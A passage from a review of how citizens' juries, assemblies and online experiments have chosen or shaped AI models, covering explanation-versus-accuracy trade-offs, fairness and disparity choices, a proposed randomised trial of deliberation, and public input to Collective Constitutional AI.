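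If Rudin is right about a task, there may be a model with system A's full explanation and system C's accuracy. It would match or beat A, B and C on both counts, so nobody would need a jury to choose it. The 15 jurors who picked A for criminal justice would then have accepted 20 extra errors per hundred decisions for an explanation they could have had without those errors.

Van der Veer and colleagues reply that complex systems can capture complicated patterns that simple ones miss, but they accept that some medical decisions don't involve such patterns, and that in those cases there is no trade-off. The ICO knew about the objection before the juries met. It kept the three systems because they simplified matters for jurors and showed what people think of accurate but opaque systems, which it expected to become more common. It admits that this choice may have led jurors to trust accuracy too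 much.

This defence is reasonable if the aim is to learn how much people value explanations. People can say what they would give up for an explanation even when the choice is hypothetical, and German researchers put the same trade-off to individuals in a 2025 experiment. But an organisation can't use the votes to pick a real model until it has measured how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an explainable model for its own task.

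Rudin's argument is strongest for criminal justice, where the data are usually tables of personal records. The invented accuracy levels are also least believable there. The four student models with published figures in the previous section were 64% to 70% accurate at predicting reoffending, and the Catalan prison tool was 71.5% accurate. Jurors considering offenders weighed explanations against a system with 95% accuracy, far above any of these models. With realistic figures, system C would have had a smaller accuracy advantage, and even more jurors might have chosen A.

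The people from industry mostly doubted that technical limits were the main obstacle. Some executives said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real problem was cost. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results, an option the jurors did not have.

### What the regulator did with the votes

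In March 2019 the ICO discussed the results at three meetings, one with data scientists and researchers, one with senior executives, and one with lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Attendees generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable, especially in health care. Jurors and policymakers met at a workshop in May.

In its interim report, published in June, the ICO concluded that no single approach to explanation suits every decision. It listed factors that might matter, including how urgent a decision is, whether the person can do anything to change a future one, and how much room there is for bias. It planned guidance based on the principles of context, transparency and accountability, with a part on which models suit which contexts.

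The ICO put a draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI* out for public consultation. In its summary of the responses, the ICO (2020) reported that 30 of the 39 people who answered the question found the different types of explanation clear. The finished guidance has three parts, and the first, *The basics of explaining AI*, covers types of explanation and contextual factors. The guidance is not a statutory code of practice and does not specify which model to use, though organisations must still follow data protection law.

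Van der Veer and colleagues say that the juries informed this guidance, and its emphasis on context matches the juries' votes. But the guidance might have been the same without them, since people at all three industry meetings also stressed context. The systems were hypothetical, so no hospital or police force could have installed the winner, and at most the juries influenced advice to organisations that choose models.

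Van der Veer and colleagues also argue that a legal right to an explanation in all circumstances may go against people's preferences and interests, particularly where explanations would reduce accuracy. A defender of that right could reply that rights are supposed to protect minorities, such as the ten jurors who thought an explanation at least fairly important for stroke patients. This reply works well if a hospital can explain decisions to the patients who ask without changing the system. But if every patient must accept a less accurate diagnosis so that some can have an explanation, the majority has a strong complaint. The legal question therefore depends on the same facts as the dispute with Rudin.

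### Assemblies that wrote rules instead

Most citizens' juries on AI have not had a list of systems to vote on. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* describes British juries that discussed policing, health care and recruitment, and asked for safeguards such as human oversight of police decisions and an outside body to audit employers. Two later assemblies, in Australia and the United States, made formal recommendations.

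The Australian jury met in March and April 2023 to decide under what circumstances, if any, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that a recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected jurors at random from the 109 eligible replies so that the group would reflect the population. Thirty people took part over 18 days, mostly online, and 28 attended the final three days in Sydney. Four of the study's authors served as the expert speakers, and each checked the others' presentations.

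The jurors wrote their recommendations in their own words, and each one needed 24 votes to be adopted. They adopted 15, all but two unanimously. The 15 included a national charter for AI in health care, an independent body to manage it, and mandatory monitoring of AI systems in use. One juror objected to a recommendation that training data should represent Australia's diversity, arguing that specialised data might serve some minority groups better.

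The tenth recommendation comes closest to choosing a model. It would let regulators approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current health care. In the British stroke diagnosis scenario, this rule would exclude system A, which is less accurate than a human expert, and allow B and C. It would not settle the choice between B and C, for which the British jurors had to decide how much an explanation mattered.

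A rule like this can cover models that nobody has built yet, and a developer can't control the result by leaving an option off a list. But if a new system finds more cancers than doctors do and also raises more false alarms, the rule doesn't settle whether the system performs "equal to or better". The regulator would have to decide how bad each kind of error is without knowing what the jurors thought.

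In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on how its government should use AI. Reporters had revealed that officials in Everett, a city in the county, were using tools such as ChatGPT for many tasks. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that the organisers mailed 15,000 letters and that 40 residents began the work in May. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives the number of residents as 40. But Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* says that only 32 people came on the first day and that 29 stayed to discuss the final recommendations. Participants met over three weekends and received $500 each.

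Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed an anonymous vote, in which each needed 80% support. The residents wanted humans to make all final decisions, an oversight board that included members of the public, and disclosure whenever staff used AI to answer an email. They unanimously supported a recommendation that the county use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. This recommendation gives officials a reason to use no model at all, an option that was not on the British juries' ballot.

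A longer report, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026), describes a debate over whether to set an error limit of 15% or 5%. These happen to be the error rates of systems B and C in the British juries. Like accuracy, a limit on total errors treats every kind of error as equally bad.

The 80% threshold for approval also affected the outcome. A proposal that AI should help employees but not replace whole departments got 79% of the vote. If all 29 residents voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than needed. The final report still listed it among the ideas with "broad support", along with others that had won a majority but less than 80%.

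Some residents said the assembly had changed their views. A software engineer who arrived keen on AI came to think more about its social effects. Another participant, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see this was "completely not an option". She also said the discussions had helped her understand how other people used AI. She may have been persuaded, or she may only have accepted the limits of the assembly's task. Another resident complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from environmental concerns. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix.

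County staff did not address the assembly, although several residents wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. A county spokesperson said the executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. As a result, residents had less chance to learn which systems the county already used and what mistakes those systems made.

Before the assembly met, the county council passed a resolution supporting it. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reports that the council recognized the finished work in July. Jared Mead, a council member who backed the project, hoped to pass as many of the recommendations as possible but expected that the council would amend some and probably could not adopt them all.

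## Experiments on how individuals choose among models

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry always talked before they voted. In most experiments on choosing models, each participant works alone, reading about the options and picking one on a screen. These experiments show how much people's choices differ before anyone tries to persuade them, and which details of the task change those choices.

### Choosing a model to predict reoffending

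Yu and colleagues built their family of models for predicting reoffending so that people without technical training could choose one. They took ProPublica's records of 11,757 American defendants, dropped incomplete records and those of people who faced only traffic or other minor charges, and drew a sample of 3,000 balanced by race and another of 1,600 balanced by gender.

The researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate each defendant's probability of reoffending. A false positive meant detaining someone who would not reoffend, and a false negative meant releasing someone who would. The researchers measured disparity by counts, and they adapted algorithms from work on fair machine learning to trade it against total errors. Such an algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose disparity stays within a limit, and tightening the limit step by step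 produces a curve of Pareto-optimal models.

On the curve for race, at a threshold of 0.45, the model with the least disparity makes 398 more errors than the most accurate model, and its disparity is 137 lower. That is about 2.9 more errors for each person by which the gap narrows. Someone choosing between only these two models should take the one with the least disparity if they think narrowing the gap by one person justifies that many more errors.

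The two models' error totals, 1,253 and 1,651, are surprisingly high. If they cover all 3,000 defendants, the most accurate model misclassifies about 42% of them and the low-disparity model about 55%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Yet Yu and colleagues report 71.5% accuracy for logistic regression on the same sample, and they don't explain the difference in their main text. The low-disparity model could still be Pareto-optimal, because a coin toss would miss more people in whichever group has more reoffenders, which counts as disparity. But some people who would accept 398 extra errors for a smaller gap might reconsider if they knew that the low-disparity model makes more errors than a coin toss would.

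In August 2019 the researchers recruited 301 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. Fifteen failed an attention check, leaving 286. One group explored the models on a screen that showed each defendant as a dot in one of four boxes, which represented the two kinds of error and the two kinds of correct prediction. Another group had the same controls but read the numbers in sentences. The third group went straight to the questions.

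| Condition | People | Correct answers about trade-offs | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | 107 | 36.7% | 5.3 |
| Dots | 93 | 55.8% | 5.5 |
| Sentences | 86 | 65.6% | 5.5 |

Both interfaces clearly helped, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But each person's score came from only two questions, and even with the better interface a third of the answers were wrong. People without an interface scored far lower but rated their understanding almost as high, so the rise in self-rated understanding among the Wikipedia editors may not mean that they understood more.

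Only the 179 people with an interface chose a model, so the random assignment tested comprehension and not choice. Their choices varied widely. On the trade-off between the two kinds of error, 29.4% chose the middle model, which made the fewest errors overall. On the trade-off between errors and disparity, 21.8% minimised disparity and 16.8% minimised errors. Of those who chose a model in between, more leaned towards reducing disparity than towards reducing errors.

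It is unclear which kind of error participants were more willing to accept. Yu and colleagues write that, among participants who did not choose the middle model, more chose the side that reduced false negatives. By their definitions, that means detaining more people to release fewer who will reoffend. But they then explain the result as a preference for releasing defendants who might reoffend. These statements contradict each other, so the study isn't evidence that the public leans towards either detention or release.

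Because participants' choices varied so much, someone has to decide how to combine them into one model. Taking the median would work for either control alone, but participants set two at once, and majority preferences can then form a cycle. Yu and colleagues suggest either using a scoring rule, such as the Borda count, or giving stakeholders a way to discuss and negotiate. The Wikipedia workshops later tried the second approach.

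The researchers also interviewed six experts on criminal justice. One imagined stakeholders saying that a false positive is "three times worse than a false negative", which would put the best threshold at 0.75 if the scores are calibrated. Another pointed out that the interface makes the trade-off clear but can't show people which balance to choose.

### The jurors' trade-off without a jury

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked individuals online to choose among nearly the same three systems that the citizens' juries had compared. The systems ranged from A, which was fully explained but least accurate, to C, which was unexplained but most accurate. The 468 people included in the analysis, mostly from the United Kingdom, took the role of someone selecting a system for an organisation.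 They spent a little over two minutes on the choice on average, whereas the jurors had five days for four scenarios.

The experiment varied three things at random:

- The context was diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.
- The description gave each system's performance either as an accuracy rate or as an error rate, so that 95% accuracy became 5% errors.
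- Participants read either that they alone were responsible and would have to justify their choice, or that it would merely feed into a final decision.

Context affected people's choices. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or lending, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Hunsicker and colleagues describe these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which overstates the effect. Their statistical model implies that about 43% of people chose system C in medicine, 31% in criminal justice, and 29% in hiring and in lending. The three factors together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so people in the same situation disagreed a great deal.

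Among jurors, 25% chose system C in the recruitment scenario and 22% in the criminal justice scenario, close to the experiment's figures. In the two medical scenarios, 86% and 92% chose it, about twice the share in the experiment. Any of three differences could explain this gap. Discussion may have persuaded jurors that accuracy matters most in medicine. Their medical scenarios were about strokes and kidney transplants, where a mistake can kill, while the online participants considered a disease of the retina. The jurors had also heard from a patient waiting for a kidney.

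Giving people error rates instead of accuracy rates had no detectable effect on which system they chose. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the data are compatible with error rates raising the odds of preferring accuracy by as much as 70%. People who read accuracy rates did trust their chosen system more and think it more competent, by slightly under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A rise in trust after a workshop therefore doesn't show that anyone would choose a different model.

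Hunsicker and colleagues left open whether accountability makes people more likely to prefer accuracy. Participants who expected to justify their choice had 1.45 times the odds of preferring accuracy, a statistically significant difference. But the effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded 106 participants who had failed a question about whether the instructions made them accountable, and they decided not to interpret it. The question matters for deliberation because people in a meeting usually have to give reasons for their choice.

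People more inclined to trust automated systems tended to prefer accuracy, and those who liked to explore technology in detail tended to prefer transparency. Participants answered the questions about these attitudes after choosing, so their choice may have influenced their answers.

### What counts as bias

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how much bias they would accept for greater accuracy. Each of the 777 participants considered one system, for prison sentences, mortgages, medical insurance or hiring. When comparing fairness with accuracy, 80% preferred the more accurate options for prison sentences, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. For each system, more than a third accepted the strongest bias offered.

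These results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose participants more often minimised disparity than errors. A likely reason is that the newer survey asked about discrimination by hair colour, which few people worry about enough to accept a very inaccurate system instead. Participants could choose a hiring system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, or one with no such bias that gave a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. In the earlier study, participants saw numbers of errors about Black and white defendants, or about men and women.

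Bosri and colleagues chose the mild word "favoring" to discourage people from giving the answer that sounded best, and they accept that different wording might change the results. Many participants also regarded a biased result as an inaccurate one, so they weren't choosing between accuracy and bias as separate things. An experiment could measure how much the description matters by keeping the error counts fixed and changing only the name of the group that suffers the errors. Until someone runs that experiment, organisers of a deliberation should assume that the wording of their model cards can affect the result as much as the meeting does.

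The choice between fairness and privacy also depended on what the system was used for. When participants weighed bias against the risk that an employee could find out whether a person's sensitive data had helped train the system, 76% put fairness first for hiring and 63% for prison sentencing, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. A community that has chosen a balance for one system therefore can't assume it will want the same balance for the next.

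Before making any of these trade-offs, participants rated how acceptable it would be for a person or an automated system to make the decision. In hiring, about 76% found a human decision acceptable and 44% an automated one. Participants also rated human decisions as more acceptable for mortgages and prison sentences, but rated the two about equally for insurance. Many people who choose a model from a list might therefore have preferred not to use any model.

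That preference may weaken when people can see how each option performs. *Efficiency Rather Than Fairness Wins For AI Decision-Making*, an article on research at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a study in which 9,000 Americans chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bail and loans, given simulated performance figures for each. According to the article, they leaned slightly towards humans but mostly picked the more efficient option.

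In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), 357 online workers considered what to do when equally accurate models disagree about a person. They disliked using one model arbitrarily, as developers normally do, and picking between the models' answers at random. They preferred to have a human decide. However, learning that such models existed did not change how fair they thought the models were. People may therefore object to how a developer chose a model without objecting to the model itself.

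### Specialists disagree too

Leaving the choice to people who know machine learning would reduce this variation only if they agree more than laypeople do. Chen and Cummings (2023) tested how well such people agree in *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*. They recruited 33 participants with some experience of machine learning, mostly computing students, and asked each to choose the best model for three datasets.

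The models were unsupervised, meaning that they looked for patterns in data without any known right answers. Each was a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of events as the product of an unseen process that moves between a fixed number of states. Allowing more states makes the model fit the data more closely, but also makes it harder to interpret and more likely to fit noise. For each dataset, Chen and Cummings trained 19 models, with two to 20 states. Participants saw which models did best on seven standard formulas that weigh fit against simplicity. They also saw which had the best average result, the most consistent results and the best worst-case result when tested on different portions of the data.

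For the medium-sized set, the same model was the most consistent and had the best worst-case result, and 31 of the 33 participants chose it. For the other two sets, a different model did best on each of the three tests, and participants disagreed on which to choose. Thirteen chose the simplest possible model for the smallest set, and one said they often prefer simplicity to accuracy. Another participant thought explaining everything with two states "sounds dangerous".

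Participants also rated how important four considerations were in each case. By the researchers' measure, 13 of the 33 participants were inconsistent about which mattered more. The datasets differed in size, which could justify changing priorities, but only two of the 13 gave that reason. More experienced participants were not noticeably more consistent.

The sample was small and the task was abstract. Participants did not know that the data came from a computer game or what the model would be used for, and ten said they wanted more context. Community stakeholders can provide that context. Without it, the specialists mostly relied on taste when the measures disagreed. If one specialist had made the decision alone, the result could easily have depended on which specialist it was.

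If people change their priorities from one task to the next without any discussion, some participants in a study of deliberation will probably change their choice of model between the start and end of a workshop even if the discussion doesn't influence them. Attitudes can also shift without discussion. In the reoffending study, 30% of the people without an interface reported a different level of trust in algorithmic predictions after only answering questions about them.

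### Studies that come close

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to discuss candidate models or not, and then measured which model they chose. Several studies include some parts of this design.

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) compared eight focus groups with 12 people who worked alone. All 43 participants considered a system that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. They could consult 36 printed sheets of questions and answers. Each participant privately stated whether the agency should deploy the system, near the start and again at the end. People working alone studied the sheets more deeply and did better on factual tasks, but they missed having others to talk to. Groups were good at finding arguments for and against the system.

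Schmude and colleagues collected private before-and-after answers, which the juries and workshops did not. But they recruited most groups through organisations, so some consisted entirely of job counsellors or trainers, and they don't describe any random assignment. Any difference between groups and individuals could therefore come from who took part in each. Participants also had only one system to accept or reject.

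In Luo, Nakao and colleagues' *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without a background in AI first ranked eight definitions of fairness for a credit-rating model. Seven gave sole or joint first place to the definition that requires groups to have equal chances of a good rating when they are alike in relevant respects, such as savings and employment. Nobody gave first place to the definition researchers use most, which requires equal chances for each group without adjusting for such differences. The researchers then assigned people to three teams of six, so that each included people with different preferences, and told each team to find a definition that all its members could approve. One person did not attend.

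All three teams reached agreement. One did so largely by counting votes and dropping the least popular options, which a computer could have done with the original rankings. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Also, choosing a fairness definition does not determine which model to use.

The best template for these experiments comes from politics. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to one of three conditions, all concerning immigration reform. Of the 402 people analysed, 198 discussed the subject by text chat in 39 small moderated groups. Another 102 worked through the same materials and questions alone, and had to spend a minimum time on each screen. The remaining 102 had access to the same information but could skip it.

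Compared with that last group, discussion raised people's sense of having learned something or changed their minds by 9 percentage points, and guided reflection alone raised it by about 5. Reflection seemed to improve scores on a factual quiz more than discussion did, by 7 points against 4, though the difference could be chance. Discussion thus had some effect beyond that of private thought, but the evidence is people's own reports of changed minds on immigration, not observed changes in which model they chose.

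People in the experiment's discussion groups had to attend at a set time, while the others could take part whenever they liked within a set period. Those who kept an appointment differed from the rest, so Minozzi and colleagues used statistical weights to correct for this. Such weights can balance only the characteristics that researchers have measured.

### The missing trial

A trial on model choice could use this design while avoiding its main weakness. Suppose an online encyclopedia wants to choose a threshold for flagging edits.

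1. All participants book a time and arrive online. They read the same model cards, with plain labels such as "good edits wrongly flagged", and take a short quiz.
2. Each person privately ranks the candidate models. The list includes "no model".
3. Only now does a computer assign people at random to four activities of equal length. Some discuss the models in groups of six. Some work through the discussion questions alone. Some read a written summary of the arguments that came up in an earlier discussion. The rest do an unrelated task.
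4. Everyone privately ranks the models again.

The group given the unrelated task shows how many people would change their ranking anyway. Comparing discussion with solitary work shows what other people add to private thought. The written summary shows whether the arguments have the same effect without a meeting. Everyone has already kept an appointment before the random draw, so people who can't attend drop out before they could distort the comparison. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a related design, in which people reflect in different ways before joining a discussion and answer questions at several stages. But everyone eventually joins a discussion, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

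The quiz needs to include a question about whom each model harms, because more information doesn't guarantee a better-informed choice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged an unfair model. Those in the two conditions with the most explanatory material were the most likely to call it fair and the least likely to notice the unfairness. A group that starts with a shared misunderstanding may only become more confident in it.

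To test whether discussion changes which model wins, researchers could randomly sort the people who worked alone into sets of six who never meet, then combine each set's final rankings with the voting rule the real groups use. If each model wins about as often in these sets as in the real groups, discussion has not changed the choice. This can happen even when many people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

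The necessary size depends on which of these effects the trial is meant to detect. Suppose 20% of people working alone would switch their first choice, compared with 35% of those in a discussion. If members of a group become only slightly more alike than strangers (a correlation of 0.1), the trial needs about 175 people in each condition, or 30 groups of six, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If group members strongly influence one another (a correlation of 0.4), it needs about 49 groups. Minozzi and colleagues had 39 groups, so a trial of about this size is feasible.

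Detecting a change in which model wins is harder, because each group then counts as a single result. Thirty groups would be enough if a model won in 40% of the sets of people who never met and 75% of the groups that deliberated. If discussion raised the model's share of wins to only 55%, the trial would need about 170 groups, or just over 1,000 people in the discussion groups alone. The two English juries and the four Wikipedia workshops were far too few to reveal such an effect, even with a comparison group.

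A first version could recruit online workers cheaply, but they would not have to live with the result. A later version should recruit patrollers and newcomers, put both in every group, and record whether the newcomers' rankings move towards the patrollers' more than the patrollers' move towards theirs. The encyclopedia could also promise in advance to use the winning threshold for a month, which would give participants a reason to take the choice seriously and let researchers see whether the organisation kept its promise.

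## Public input gathered online

In one online project, more than 500 people from 69 countries advised on how to build a model that predicts who has public health insurance in the United States. In another, about 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot. Participants in both projects took part alone, without discussing the options, so the results show what large numbers of people want without discussion but not what discussion adds. The projects also show how much the organisers still decide after the public has answered.

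### Eight decisions and 784,896 combinations

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked the public how to build a model rather than which finished model to choose. The model would use American census data to predict whether someone with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. A local government could use its predictions to decide where to run information campaigns, but might then overlook uninsured people whom the model wrongly labelled as insured. The project was a case study, and no government planned to use the model.

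Four of the decisions affect the model itself:

| Decision | Options | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data to train on | Any combination of nine racial and ethnic groups | 511 |
| Which sensitive features to leave out | Race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| How to record income | Exact amount, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
| Type of model | Simple (logistic regression) or complex (random forest) | 2 |

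Each of the nine groups can be included or left out, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations, excluding the empty one. Multiplying the four numbers gives 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models.

The other four decisions concern how to test a model for fairness. A developer can choose between two measures of fairness. They can compare every pair of racial groups, or compare only the largest group with everyone else. They can test the model on any of six populations, such as one big city or the whole country. And if they left some groups out of the training data, they can include those groups in the test or leave them out again. That makes 2 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 48 ways to test each model, and 16,352 × 48 = 784,896 combinations of model and test.

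The way a developer tests a model can change how fair it looks without changing its predictions. If a developer leaves a small group out of both training and testing, the test can't reveal errors about that group. When Simson and colleagues ran all the combinations, the fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1, and much of the variation came from the testing decisions.

### Who answered, and what they chose

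The participants came mostly from a music-themed citizen science site, where volunteers take part in research for fun. They first played a game, guessing whether music clips came from an AI, and then answered the design questions. Of 1,403 recorded sessions, 375 reached the end. The researchers analysed 534 sessions from 517 people, including partial answers. About 37% lived in the United States, 62% were men, and the average age was 29. Simson and colleagues state that this was a convenience sample and doesn't represent the general public.

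Each question began with a short explanation of the trade-off. For the type of model, for example, the trade-off was between ease of understanding and the ability to learn complex patterns. Most questions asked which options were acceptable and allowed several answers. People could also say that they didn't understand, decline to answer or suggest something else.

For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand it, but the survey did not check whether the rest did. Unlike the Wikipedia editors in the workshops, participants saw no error rates, so they had to choose what went into a model without knowing what mistakes it would make.

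About half of the participants wanted to train the model on all nine racial and ethnic groups. The most common full set of answers was to include every group, use both race and sex, keep exact incomes and choose the complex model. The same set with incomes in $10,000 bands came a very close second. For testing, the most popular approach was to include all groups, compare each of them separately and use data from the whole population. Participants split almost evenly on the measure of fairness.

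The second most common answer about training data was to use only white people's data. Simson and colleagues suspect the introduction may have encouraged this, since it explained that developers sometimes leave out small groups to protect privacy or simplify the analysis. Some people may also have misread the question. Its list of racial categories looked much like the one on a census form, with "White alone" at the top, and a hurried participant could have ticked their own race. A moderator in a live discussion could have asked these people what they meant.

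The researchers also compared answers between groups of participants:

- Participants were more likely to include a racial group if they belonged to it, with odds about 2.4 times as high.
- Americans were more likely than people elsewhere to include each of the nine groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for white people's data.
- Half the participants, chosen at random, saw how large each group was. This had no detectable effect, even though the smallest group made up less than 0.1% of the data.
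- People who rated their knowledge of AI highly suggested alternative fairness measures more often, but did not differ significantly in which of the two listed measures they chose.

The first result matters because some groups had very few participants. Of the 199 American participants, nine identified as Black, four as American Indian or Alaska Native, and one as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Comparisons between individual countries are weak for the same reason. The study's companion page, *Using Participatory Input to Navigate the Machine Learning Multiverse*, has a separate chart for each country where at least five people answered every question.

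### What the votes did to the list of models

Simson and colleagues trained and tested all 16,352 models on the list, without removing any based on the answers. They then used the answers in two ways.

The researchers first settled three of the four testing decisions. They kept both measures of fairness because the vote on that question was so close, which left two fairness scores for each model, or 32,704 in all. The most popular answers matched what the researchers considered a sensible way to test, so it's unclear what they would have done if the public had disagreed.

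The researchers then weighted the models by popularity. Each participant had one vote, which they divided equally among the models that fitted that person's answers. Someone who accepted both types of model and two ways of recording income, but gave a single answer to the other questions, contributed a quarter of a vote to each of four models.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. They measured disparity as the largest gap between any two racial groups. On these measures, the models that participants favoured clustered closer to the Pareto-optimal ones than the full set did, and the most popular model was very close to them.

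This is good evidence that a lay vote need not produce a bad model. It is weaker evidence that voting improves one, because an engineer who kept all the data and picked the more powerful method would have chosen the same model the voters favoured. But professionals don't always keep all the data. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 38 of which left out some racial groups.

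The fairness question has a labelling problem like the one in the Wikipedia study. The survey described "sensitivity" as finding as many people without public insurance as possible. Elsewhere, the paper treats a prediction that someone has insurance as the positive result, which would make sensitivity the share of insured people the model correctly identifies. If the researchers calculated their scores that way, people who voted for sensitivity got a different measure from the one they wanted. The consequences were limited because the researchers reported results for both measures.

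For real projects, Simson and colleagues suggest letting the public rule out options and developers choose among the rest. If the public insisted on training with all nine groups, for example, only 32 of the 16,352 models would remain. But a majority could use this power against a minority, and Simson and colleagues warn against a "tyranny of the majority". Their own study didn't require a final choice because nobody was going to use the model.

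### When equally good models disagree about a person

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, the survey in which online workers preferred human judgement to an arbitrary model, each respondent considered two equally good models that disagreed about one of eight tasks:

- offering patients a preventative care plan
- finding tumours in scans
- putting underperforming employees on probation
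- choosing whose taxes to audit
- upgrading airline passengers to first class
- rebooking passengers from an overfull flight
- giving customers early access to an app with discounts
- removing fake online reviews

The researchers chose these tasks from a list of 18 after 199 other people rated how much was at stake in each and how uncertain the right answer was.

Respondents first answered in their own words, before seeing any options. About two-thirds suggested leaving the decision to a person. More than 80% did so for tumours, care plans and job probation, but only about half did for tax audits and seat upgrades. A few suggested asking the person affected, such as the passenger the airline wanted to rebook.

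They then chose one method from each of eight pairs. The table shows how often they chose each method when it was an option. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* gives the first and last figures directly, and the others follow from the differences it reports.

| What to do when the models disagree | Chosen when offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
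| Train a more complex model and use its answer | 61% |
| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Use the original model's answer | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Decide at random | 28% |

The preference for human experts was stronger in the high-stakes tasks. Some options came with a small drawback, such as $5 more on an air fare or a 15-minute longer wait to see a doctor. Respondents usually avoided these drawbacks, but they made no statistically significant difference in the tasks about tumours, care plans and job probation.

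Part of the preference for humans may come from how the survey described the models. Respondents were told that the organisation checks its AI by seeing how often it agrees with human experts. By that standard the expert is always right, so anyone who wanted the correct answer had a good reason to ask the expert. The survey also did not mention that doctors and tax inspectors disagree with one another.

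If equally good models disagree about a large share of cases, sending all of those cases to a person removes much of the reason for having a model. The researchers suggest first using a more complex model to reduce disagreements, then giving experts only the cases still in doubt.

The 42% figure for the original model may not reflect how people would view community deliberation, even though deliberation also ends with one model that decides everybody's case. In the survey, developers had picked the model without asking anyone. Respondents might have felt differently about a model that patients or passengers had chosen after hearing the alternatives, but the survey didn't include that option. It also left out using whichever model treats groups most fairly, because there are several conflicting definitions of fairness. All eight situations were hypothetical, so no organisation had to choose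 a method afterwards.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has no single threshold that a community could set. Developers influence its behaviour partly through written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, they write a constitution, a list of principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI uses these principles to choose the better of two possible responses, over many such pairs, and the language model learns to produce more responses like the ones chosen.

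In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public could supply the principles. The project was a partnership between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the survey company didn't track it. They excluded anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI.

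The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on up to 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

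Participants could react to each other's statements but not reply to them. Someone who disagreed with a rule could not ask its author why they wanted it, and could propose a compromise only by adding a new statement. Huang and colleagues accept that letting participants deliberate could have produced "a more reflective public voice".

The researchers turned the votes into a constitution in several steps:

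1. They started the process with 21 example statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that a constitution could not put into effect. "The AI should report illegal activity" went out for this last reason. This left 275 statements.
3. They used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement on how well it did in both.
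4. They accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

The third step scores each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agrees with it by the share of the other. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, just above the effective cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.475 and fails, although it would have about 79% support overall with this study's group sizes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because it lets the smaller group block a statement that the larger one likes. But it protects only groups that the software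 detects. People with a rare disability would have almost no effect on the score, since they would be a tiny part of any group they were in.

For half the statements, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by at least 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground. It may also reflect how general the statements were, since few people will vote against honesty or respect. Huang and colleagues point out that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. Discussion would probably be most useful on these questions, which the vote did not cover.

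### How the public's model differed

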